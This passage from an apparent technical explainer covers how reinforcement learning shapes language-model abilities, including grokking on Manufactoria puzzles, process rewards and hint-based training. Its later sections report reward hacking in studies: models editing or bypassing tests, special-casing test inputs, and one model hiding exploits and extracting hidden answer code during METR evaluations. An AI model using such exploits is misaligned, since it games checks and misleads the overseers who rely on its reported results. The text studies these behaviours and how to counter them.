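Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer a simpler explanation of how new abilities can appear. (They are not the group behind the survey of training methods.) If a problem takes n steps, and each succeeds with probability q independently of the others, the probability of solving it is

P = qⁿ

In a ten-step chain, raising the success rate of each step, q, from 0.6 to 0.95 raises the chance that the whole chain succeeds, P, from about 0.6% to about 60%. Making each step about 1.6 times as reliable therefore makes the whole chain about 100 times as likely to succeed. For small changes, a 1% relative increase in q raises P by about n% in relative terms, where n is the number of steps.

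A model can seem unable to solve a problem even when it can do every part of it, as with the 20-decision proof in the previous section. In the paper's example, a problem has five steps, and the model has a 0.3 probability of getting each one right, so it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Such a model would fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the success rate becomes 17%.

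Wang and colleagues tested this with four artificial algebraic systems, including disguised arithmetic and the moves of a Rubik's Cube. In the simplest, a state is three letters, and combining two states means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting from A = 0 and wrapping round after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

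Before training, the models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on these was about 60%. To check the formula, the team measured the accuracy of each step separately and multiplied the results. The product correlated strongly with accuracy on whole problems, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

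A high correlation does not show that steps succeed independently. Suppose a model understands the notation in half of its attempts and gets every step right in those, but gets each step right only 20% of the time in the rest. Its average accuracy per step is 60%, yet it completes about half of all ten-step chains, rather than the 0.6% expected if steps were independent. Some string functions can have the opposite effect and lower the completion rate below the independent estimate, because they lengthen the string and make later steps harder.

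Training on single operations also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously done well, though this mostly didn't happen with the Qwen models. GRPO raises the average reward, so a large gain on one operation can outweigh a loss on another.

### A new ability or a sharper old one

At first sight the two experiments conflict. Practice on single steps was enough for many multi-step problems in the algebraic systems, but it hardly helped with nested string functions. The formula qⁿ assumes that the model attempts every step in the right order. One can add a factor c for the probability that it does:

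P ≈ c qⁿ

A rough calculation from the error counts suggests that most of the string model's improvement came from c. If the percentages refer to all responses, the model handled the nesting correctly less than 15% of the time before it practised on pairs, and about 83% of the time afterwards (the 28% it got right plus the 55% with a slip in one function). An accuracy of 0.7 per function fits the later result, since 0.83 × 0.7³ is about 28%. With the same accuracy per function and c at 0.15, the model would have solved 5% of the problems, which is roughly its actual score before the practice. In the algebraic systems, the models presumably knew how to work through an expression already, and most of the improvement came from q.

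The case for a new ability is therefore stronger for the string functions. The model learned to combine operations it already knew, not just to carry them out more accurately, and the skill extended to functions, depths and a puzzle on which it had never practised combining anything. But it had solved some pairs before the reinforcement learning began, and Llama's training data certainly included plenty of code with nested functions. The 116,000 single-function examples in the first stage may also have taught the model to stop after one function, in which case the second stage partly restored an ability the first had suppressed.

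How to describe this depends on what counts as an ability. Yuan and colleagues require the model to combine existing skills in a new way that lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before. Wang and colleagues ask only whether the model can solve the problem within a practical number of attempts, so for them improving the individual steps is enough. Someone who asks whether any step was new to the model could accept all of these results and still call the process sharpening.

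The facts are also disputed. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with 11 numbers whose labels were scrambled. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, and others give the result and ask for the starting number. The model had already learned to solve the second type by undoing the operations from last to first, and reinforcement learning made it much better at this method. Its accuracy on longer problems of this type rose from 38.9% to 96.0% after reinforcement learning on problems of that length. These problems average 7.5 steps, so if accuracy is qⁿ for n steps, accuracy per step (q) would have risen from about 88% to 99.5%.

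If fine-tuning had included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the model's skill to problems with three to five parts. But it brought no improvement on combined problems if the model had seen only the separate kinds during fine-tuning, even though the model could solve each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe this finding as "in tension with" Yuan and colleagues' result.

The studies differ in model, task and training method, so any of these could be the reason. Another possible reason is the difficulty of the first combined problems. Yuan and colleagues began with two-part problems, some of which their model could already solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with problems of at least three parts, where a model that had never combined anything would rarely earn a reward. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, direct reinforcement learning failed on chains of four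 functions, which fits this explanation. However, nobody has tested the explanation by letting Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model practise on two-part problems first.

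## Manufactoria puzzles: learning a task the model never solved at the start

Yuan and colleagues' model could solve some two-function problems before reinforcement learning, so the training had successes to build on. If every attempt fails, policy gradient has nothing to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons about this kind of training, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the base model.

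At the start of reinforcement learning, a model often fails every attempt at some problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics training set, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once. This can happen even when a task requires no outside facts. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that existing methods fail on a search task that involves finding a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of length ten.

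In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) took the same Qwen model from no recorded successes on one kind of puzzle to solving nearly all of them. The puzzles come from DELTA, the team's collection of artificial programming problems.

### A programming language made for the experiment

Manufactoria is a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape, a row of colours that can include red (R), blue (B), yellow (Y) and green (G). Sun and colleagues replaced the game's factory layouts with short text programs made of two kinds of instruction. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape, and that colour determines which instruction the robot goes to next. A painter adds a colour to the end of the tape. The program accepts a robot that reaches the program's end and rejects one that takes an undefined branch or loops forever.

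The team argues that no model could have seen these problems in pretraining, because solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites and the team created both the text language and the puzzles. The prompt explains the language and gives a small example, so the model starts with a description but no practice. The underlying idea is much older and is standard in computer science courses. A program made of pullers is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols.

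The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the program must accept a tape if it contains a certain sequence, such as BRRR. There were 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each test puzzle and never wrote a program that passed all of a puzzle's tests.

One published failed attempt came fairly close. The model took the right approach, proposing a finite state machine that tracks how much of BRRR has appeared so far, but it mishandled the case where the next colour doesn't match. The table compares this program with one the model wrote for the same puzzle after training.

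| Matched so far | Next colour | Program before training | Program after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | R | Reject | Keep looking for a B |
| B | B | Reject | Count the new B as the start |
| BR | B | Reject | Count the new B as the start |
| BRR | B | Reject | Count the new B as the start |

The first program therefore accepts only tapes that begin with BRRR. It rejects BBRRR, although the model's explanation lists that tape as accepted. As published, the program also leaves out the keyword that marks an instruction as a puller.

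### Partial credit, then pass or fail

With a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, GRPO made no progress on HAS. The team then rewarded each program with the share of tests it passed. The reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.

A likely reason for the stall is that partial credit encourages near misses as well as correct programs. For example, a group of 16 programs for one puzzle might contain eight poor ones, seven near misses and one correct one.

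| Program | Number | Tests passed | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage with pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 8 | 50% | −0.98 | −0.26 |
| Near miss | 7 | 85% | +0.88 | −0.26 |
| Correct | 1 | 100% | +1.68 | +3.87 |

Partial credit gives the near misses a combined 6.2 units of encouragement and the correct program only 1.7, while pass-or-fail scoring gives all the encouragement to the correct program. But pass-or-fail scoring only helps once some group contains a correct program, and partial credit can bring the model to that point.

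Sun and colleagues therefore trained the model with partial credit first, then switched to pass-or-fail scoring. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 programs. If one program in 1,000 is correct, about half of the steps will include at least one success. After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, or about 350,000 attempts. It then rose sharply to nearly 100%, and the trained model also solved the test puzzles.

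The team calls this jump *grokking*. The word originally described networks that memorise their training examples and only much later begin to solve new ones, whereas here the jump is in the success rate on the training puzzles themselves. The team also describes the jump as the moment the model discovers the key strategy, but the curve alone doesn't prove that, because the two-strategy example produced the same shape without any discovery.

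The same pattern appeared with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, and with a second set of puzzles called REGEX. In the REGEX run, performance collapsed when training continued long after the jump. Qwen could already solve a REGEX puzzle occasionally, and a 100-step warm-up again made learning faster and steadier than training on pass-or-fail rewards alone.

The recipe failed on a harder family, PREPEND, in which the program must put colours such as BR at the beginning of the tape. Painters can add only to the end. If the tape is all red and blue, one solution is to paint a yellow marker followed by BR, then move each original colour from the front to the back until the marker is first. Partial credit rose slightly and then stalled, and no program passed every test. Presumably, the programs that earned partial credit were not close enough to a correct one.

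### Shortening the plateau

Each run took about three days per 1,000 steps on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so a plateau of hundreds of steps is expensive. The team tried to shorten the plateau by storing successful programs and adding up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, but improvement after it was slower than in ordinary training, perhaps because the stored programs came from older versions of the model.

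The team also tried showing the model which tests its program had failed and letting it continue from there. This made the jump happen earlier too, but it made training less stable. The model often kept its original program after receiving the feedback.

Easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, as in the path-following experiments, but only if they were the right kind. The team first trained the model on basic puzzles, such as checking how a tape starts, and then on one of two intermediate families. In REGEX puzzles, the program must check whether a tape fits a repeating pattern. In COMPR puzzles, it must treat the tape as a binary number and check, for example, whether it is at least 27. The two families were about equally hard for the models tested. After REGEX, the model mastered HAS almost completely, but after COMPR its success rate on HAS stayed low. REGEX and HAS both involve matching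 patterns, so practice on REGEX probably made correct HAS programs more likely. A suitable related family may not exist for every task, whereas partial credit requires only a set of tests.

### Where the skill transferred

The HAS result shows that the model could handle new puzzles of the same kind. To study wider transfer, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately on BouncingSim, a task in which the model writes a program that calculates where a bouncing object will be at a given time. The object and its container are polygons, and each problem adds a complication such as gravity, a moving container or several objects.

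The training set contained 6,000 basic problems with one complication each. The starting model could solve a few of them, so the team used a pass-or-fail reward from the beginning. The success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200, and the team stopped training at step 300.

| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, one complication | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
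| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |
| Basic, two complications together | 60–70% |
| Perfectly repeating paths | Near zero |

The harder levels have faster objects and tighter containers with more sides. The model did surprisingly well on problems that combined two complications, although it had practised each only separately and had almost never solved such problems before training. The OMEGA experiments in mathematics had found much weaker transfer to combined skills. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine, because a program can include one part for a moving container and another for gravity.

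In the last row, the object bounces back and forth along the same line forever. In a rotating container, this happens when the container turns by a whole number of sides between impacts. These paths obey the same laws of motion as any other, so a fully general simulation should presumably get them right. The near-zero score suggests that the trained model's programs were less general than their success on ordinary problems implies.

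### How new was the HAS strategy?

Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can discover strategies that the base model could not carry out. The evidence is stronger than in most such studies, but zero successes in a sample doesn't mean that the success rate was zero. The starting model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, or 12,800 in total. If its average success rate was r, the chance of seeing no successes was

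(1 − r)¹²·⁸⁰⁰

where the exponent is 12,800. This falls below 5% only when r is above about 0.023%, so the model might still have solved one puzzle in every 4,300 attempts. The bound for any single puzzle is much looser, at about 2.3%. The failure of pass-or-fail training hints at a lower average rate, since every step made another 768 attempts, although a few isolated successes might have had too little effect to start the climb.

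The partial credit also guided the model. Nobody showed it a correct program, but people chose a score that gave more credit to programs that handled more tapes. The jump therefore doesn't show that training with only a pass-or-fail reward can find a strategy the model never uses, and on HAS such training found no correct program.

The published failure also shows that the model already had the idea of a finite automaton. It learned what to do after a mismatch and how to write the result reliably in an unfamiliar language. This is clearly a new ability by the practical standard that Wang and colleagues use for multi-step problems, because the model went from at most one success in thousands of attempts to solving nearly every puzzle on the first try. It would not count as new under a stricter definition that requires ideas absent from the base model.

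### How the cost depends on the starting model

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved how many scored attempts this kind of training needs. In their setting, a response consists of N steps with k choices at each, and exactly one response is correct. Let α be the probability that the base model gives the correct response to a problem. Apart from logarithmic factors, a version of policy gradient can raise that probability to 1 − ε with about

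(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

scored attempts. The margin γ measures how clearly the model's internal features separate the right next choice from the wrong ones. The term 1/α appears because a model that succeeds with probability α needs an average of 1/α attempts to see its first success.

If α shrinks no faster than polynomially as responses get longer, the number of attempts needed stays manageable, and the paper counts the problem as within the base model's support. A model that does no better than random guessing among k choices at each of N steps has α = 1/kᴺ, which shrinks exponentially with N. With 10 choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible responses. Making that many attempts would take about 19 trillion training runs as long as R1-Zero's.

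A process reward can avoid this. In the theorem, it tells the learner after each step whether everything so far is correct. The learner can then try choices for the first step until one is right, keep it, and go on to the second. Finding the correct response by guessing takes about 10 tries per step, or 200 in all. The general cost is at most about

(Nk + 1/ε) / γ²

so it grows in proportion to the length of the response instead of exponentially.

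The table shows the average number of tries a base model needs to find the correct 20-step response once, for different chances of making the right choice at each step.

| Chance of the right choice | Chance of a correct response | Attempts, scoring only the result | Tries, scoring each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 200 |
| 30% | 1 in 29 billion | 29 billion | 67 |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 1 million | 40 |
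| 80% | 1 in 87 | 87 | 25 |

Step-by-step scores help a weak model enormously but a strong model only slightly. When the base model's success rate at each step rises from 30% to 80%, less than a threefold improvement, training on final results alone goes from hopeless to easy.

The paper also considers the average error over many problems. Suppose that on 5% of problems, a base model has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly. It can improve quickly on the others, but to bring the average error well below 5% it has to learn some of that 5%. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm that learns only from outcome rewards can do this much more efficiently. They call this the base model barrier. Better pretraining doesn't remove it in general. If there are too few labelled examples, any method may leave some problems at the level of random guessing,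 and if there are enough, ordinary supervised training already reaches the target error.

In a simulation with 128 steps and 32 choices per step, the pretrained model had less than a one in a trillion chance of success on 4 of 32 groups of inputs. Policy gradient with outcome rewards left all four near zero, while process rewards raised their average. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on MATH-500 and found that neither solved any of the hardest problems. This is weaker evidence, because 64 attempts per problem are too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from one in 1,000.

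The theorems cover only linear models with fixed features. Training changes how such a model uses its features but can't create new ones, whereas training a real network can. The theorems also assume one correct response, but many programs solve a HAS puzzle, and a chain of thought can take countless forms. The formulas therefore can't predict how many attempts a particular language model will need.

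The barrier is also a worst-case result, so it covers sets of problems where progress on one doesn't help with another. Practice on REGEX evidently did help with HAS, which amounts to raising α before training on HAS began. The barrier applies to a base model that can't first practice on a problem that helps in this way.

The theorem also assumes that the process reward is always accurate. For many tasks, no program can check each step, and judging the steps of a mathematical argument takes a lot of work. Sun and colleagues' partial credit scores finished programs, so it is not a process reward, but it helped in a similar way by rewarding partly successful attempts.

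### Partial solutions as hints

Qu and colleagues looked for a remedy using math problems, where an almost correct answer usually gets no reward. They collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, each up to 32,000 tokens long. With ordinary GRPO training, the model eventually succeeded on only about 6% of them.

Several standard remedies didn't help. The team tried a bonus for more varied text and looser limits on how far an update can raise a token's probability. Both made the output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts did no better, because that reward is also zero until an attempt succeeds.

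Adding 256 easier problems to 256 hard ones was harmful: the model improved on the hard problems at first but levelled off lower than when it trained on them alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which training favours problems that already bring rewards. As the model concentrates on what works for the easy problems, it may lose the variety it needs for the hard ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, describes a typical run in which the share of problems the model couldn't solve in 16 attempts fell at first and later rose again. After step 150, the unsolved problems included some that the base model had been able to solve.

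In the path-following task, by contrast, easy examples were essential, perhaps because they were shorter versions of the same task, whereas two competition problems may have few steps in common. Qu and colleagues' smallest experiment fits this explanation. When they trained a model on one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed progress on the hard one considerably, and a closely related one gave better results.

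Their own method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution as a hint and tells it to continue. The team tries several lengths and keeps the shortest hint from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random beginning shorter than a quarter of the solution. Training uses equal numbers of problems with and without the hint. In the 20-step example, where the model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, supplying the first ten steps would cut the average number of attempts from about a million to 1,024.

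The model still has to learn to solve the problem without the hint, and the training never rewards it for copying the hint's text. Qu and colleagues argue that practice with hints teaches the model how to finish from a promising position, so it then only has to reach a similar position by itself. The model also tends to restate and reconsider the hint while working, which gives it practice with the earlier part of the solution. To test this explanation, the team told the model to continue without repeating or referring to the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them, as the explanation predicts.

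*Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, compares POPE with ordinary GRPO on the 2025 AIME and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Test | Measure | GRPO | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | pass@1 | 49.6% | 53.1% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@16 | 81.4% | 82.6% |
| HMMT 2025 | pass@1 | 31.0% | 37.8% |
| HMMT 2025 | pass@16 | 63.8% | 67.5% |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so the 1.2-point difference in pass@16 is less than half a problem. The gains on HMMT are larger. POPE also requires a known solution to every hard training problem, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

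### Varying the plan before the action

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no solutions. It is for agents, language models that act in an environment over several steps, for example by operating a phone. Making an agent's actions more random often changes nothing important. In one task, the agent has to change a new file's extension from .md to .txt, which it can do only through a drop-down menu. In 16 attempts with ordinary sampling, the agent tapped slightly different points on the file name and never opened the menu.

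Strategy-Guided Exploration has the model write a short plan before each action. It samples the plan at a high temperature and the action at a lower one, so the plans have different goals but the model still carries out each one carefully. In the file example, this produced taps on several controls, including the menu. During training, the model sometimes gets a plan that failed earlier on the same task and has to criticise it and propose another. At other times it gets a plan that worked and has to write a new one inspired by it.

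The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved 69% of 606 hard programming problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training with Strategy-Guided Exploration, its average success rate was 73%, compared with 64% for the best of the other training methods. An average success rate can't be higher than the share of problems a model sometimes solves, so the model trained with Strategy-Guided Exploration must have solved at least 4% of the problems, or about 24, that the starting model had missed every time.

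As with HAS, the starting model may still have had some chance of solving the problems it missed, since its success rate on a problem could be as high as 0.15% even after 2,048 failures. In the programming tasks, the model could also read error messages and the results of failed tests, in addition to receiving a score. In the phone tasks and a set of tasks that involved calling apps, the trained model's average success rate stayed below the starting model's best pass@k.

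The trained models also did better on tasks they were not trained on. The table shows their average success rates on a single attempt.

| Tasks | Starting model | GRPO | Strategy-Guided Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Operating a phone | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household robot (simulated) | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Calling apps | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

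The GRPO models also wrote a plan before each action, so the improvement comes from more varied plans and the use of earlier ones, not from planning itself. When Szot and colleagues removed either the added variety or the earlier plans from training on especially hard programming problems, performance fell. Failed plans helped the model more than successful ones did.

The method depends on a model that can generate different plans and follow them. On the especially hard problems, it helped models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, but a model with 600 million parameters scored close to zero with or without it.

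## Reward hacking: strategies that earn the score without doing the task

In most of the cases so far, a high score meant that the model had done what the researchers wanted. A program that passes a thorough set of Manufactoria tests, for example, has almost certainly solved the puzzle. But if there is an easier way to earn the score, the same training can teach the model to use it just as reliably. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without completing the intended task, and a method of doing so is called an exploit.

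The REINFORCE update does not depend on what the designers intended. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), training therefore reinforces an exploit just as it would a real solution. Known exploits in programming tasks include editing or deleting the tests, ending the program early with a signal of success, and special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

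### How special-casing spreads

Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the length of the shortest route through a road network. The prompt shows three test networks with the answers 12, 7 and 31, and the reward is 1 for passing all three tests. Writing a program that searches for the route is hard for this model, so its attempts to do so pass only 25% of the time. A special-cased program checks which test network it was given and returns 12, 7 or 31. It passes 95% of the time but is useless on any other network.

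If the model special-cases in 2% of its attempts at the start, the two-strategy arithmetic is unchanged because the success rates again differ by 0.7. The table assumes that every honest program that passes is correct and that the model gets no better at writing honest programs.

| Time | Special-cased attempts | Average reward | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.26 | 24.5% |
| 31 | 10% | 0.32 | 22.5% |
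| 41 | 50% | 0.60 | 12.5% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.88 | 2.5% |

The reward more than triples while the share of correct programs falls by 90%. Someone watching only the reward would think training was going well.

In practice the model may also get better at solving the problem honestly. If honest programs passed 90% of the time, the difference would be only 0.05, and special-casing would take 14 times as long to become common. Exploits therefore have the largest advantage on problems the model can't yet solve. On such problems GRPO also strongly reinforces a lone success, whether or not it is honest.

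### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

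DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, attributes the CoastRunners result to a shaping reward, which rewards an agent for progress towards a goal. Some shaping rewards don't change which behaviour is best. For example, if the designer assigns a value to every position and rewards the agent at each step by the change in value, a full circle earns nothing in total, because the boat ends where it began. The CoastRunners targets instead gave points again on every lap, so the boat could keep adding to its score by circling.

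Box surfing also relied on a quirk the designers hadn't foreseen, but the seekers that used it did find the hiders, whereas the boat did not do its task at all.

### Countdown with an editable test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking in language models with a version of the Countdown puzzle. The model receives two files and can rewrite both. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other contains the test. For the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, an honest solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model could instead change the target to 62 and write 25 + 30 + 3 + 4, or rewrite the test so that it always reports success.

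The team trained the models with GRPO and rewarded them for passing the test, with an additional reward for the right format. The team also checked every expression against the original puzzle but did not use the result in training. A response counted as a hack if it passed the test but failed this check.

Of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack the reward, and the other six got better at the puzzle itself.

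The team then fine-tuned the six models on solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before training them again. As developers commonly do, it kept only the solutions that passed the test, 15,599 of about 16,000. But o4-mini had occasionally tampered with the test when it couldn't find an answer, so about 1.2% of the examples were hacks. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, however, several had begun to exploit the test, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked more than 96% of the puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout.

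The two-strategy arithmetic suggests how so few examples could matter. If they raise an exploit's frequency from one attempt in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the exploit may still not appear in an ordinary evaluation, but it takes over about a hundred times sooner.

To test the effect of the examples more directly, the team fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 solutions each and varied the share of those solutions that were hacks. All three models began to hack later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share also affected the final hacking rate, which levelled off at about 19% when the share was 5% and at roughly 45–52% when it was higher.

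Some models stopped producing correct solutions they had previously been able to find, as in the special-casing example. Hacking also spread to HumanEval, a programming benchmark, where the team showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Another language model judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share judged to be hacks rose from 4% before any training to 41% after both stages. These hacks mostly copied expected answers into the code, whereas the fine-tuned models had learned to override the test in Countdown. The exact percentages are uncertain because the judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers.

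### Exploits found by trial and exploits learned from text

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was given no examples of hacking for this task, so it had to find an exploit through its own attempts. It hacked about 60% of the puzzles, always by changing the target to a number it could reach, and never edited the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been trained on o4-mini's solutions, almost always replaced the test's check with one that reports success. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a particular exploit as well as a tendency to cheat. The models' different sizes may also explain some of the difference, but o4-mini's own hacks did include tampering with the check, which is consistent with that conclusion.

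A model can also read about an exploit without seeing it used. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes artificial documents that researchers added to a model's mid-training data, which mention methods such as ending a program before the test reaches the line that would fail. The documents describe these methods as misaligned, but a reader can still learn from them how the methods work.

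Instructions can make a large difference too. In *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers at the nonprofit AI laboratory EleutherAI tried many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. This fits the six models in Countdown-Code that did not hack at first, because a loophole has no effect on training until some attempt uses it.

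The first such attempt may be accidental. In another experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned a language model, GPT-OSS-20b, on examples of exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 35 of 56 successful exploits contained no such words. Later in training, that fell to 32 of 192. The researchers say the early exploits looked accidental and the later ones deliberate. Their prompts contained hints about the loopholes and the training was supervised, so the experiment doesn't show how exploits begin in reinforcement learning. But policy gradient could reinforce even an accidental exploit, just as it probably reinforced accidental hits with the edge of the paddle in Pong.

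### Right answers without useful reasoning

A model may give a right answer without having reached it through the reasoning it writes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures of the connection between a model's written reasoning and its answer.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the chain of thought. The researchers cut the chain off after k of its T tokens and calculate the probability pₖ that the model would now give its eventual answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the whole chain, and average over all the cuts:

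CIR = (1/T) Σ D(pₖ, p_T)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions. It is zero when the probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% from the first word to the last, CIR is zero, and the chain of thought made no difference. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the chain and 90% for the second, CIR is about 0.18, using natural logarithms.

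*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether someone else could follow the chain of thought. The researchers delete the answer from it and ask a second model to work out the answer, once with the original question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which the two answers match. It is a lenient test, because the chain can omit steps and still pass.

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 kinds of task, including geometry, puzzles and matrix operations. Training generally improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

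On many tasks the model apparently didn't need to reason in writing. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, a second version trained to answer immediately did about as well as the one that reasoned, averaging 5 percentage points higher. On tasks where either measure ended high, the reasoning version was 18 points ahead.

This has the same cause as reward hacking, though it isn't quite reward hacking because the answers are correct. Wen and colleagues' proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning doesn't apply if the model's answer is fixed before it starts writing, because the quality of the reasoning then has no effect on the reward. Harder tasks can make the reward depend on the reasoning again. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

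Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning on a few clear explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers left out. They tried this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. The table gives approximate values at the end of reinforcement learning.

| Explanations studied first | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
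| None | 0.05 | Under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets.

The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward and needs no explanations. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, while accuracy stayed about the same. The model could exploit a reward for SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the team also measured SR after removing paraphrases of the question, and it still improved. Neither reward reliably raised accuracy on tasks that the model could almost never solve.

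### A result that depends on how cheating counts

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found so much cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably estimate the model's abilities. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. It considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

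| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts reward-hacking attempts as failures, but this may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

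The detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found in a public model with its standard agent software. This doesn't show which stage of training produced the cheating. Training may have rewarded exploits, but the model could also have learned them from text or demonstrations. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### What better scoring can fix

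If a program can recognise an exploit, the simplest remedy is to reward the exploit less. In the special-casing example, an honest attempt earns 0.25 on average and an exploit earns 0.95. Cutting the reward for a detected exploit from 1 to 0.5 would lower the exploit average to 0.475, which is still higher than the honest average, so exploits would continue to spread. Cutting the reward to 0.25 would lower the exploit average to about 0.24, just below that of honest attempts.

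A detector that misses some exploits can be good enough on one task and fail on another. Suppose it catches 90% of exploits and gives those a reward of zero. Exploits then earn 0.095 on average, which is less than honest attempts earn if they pass 25% of the time. On a harder problem, where honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, exploits would still earn more.

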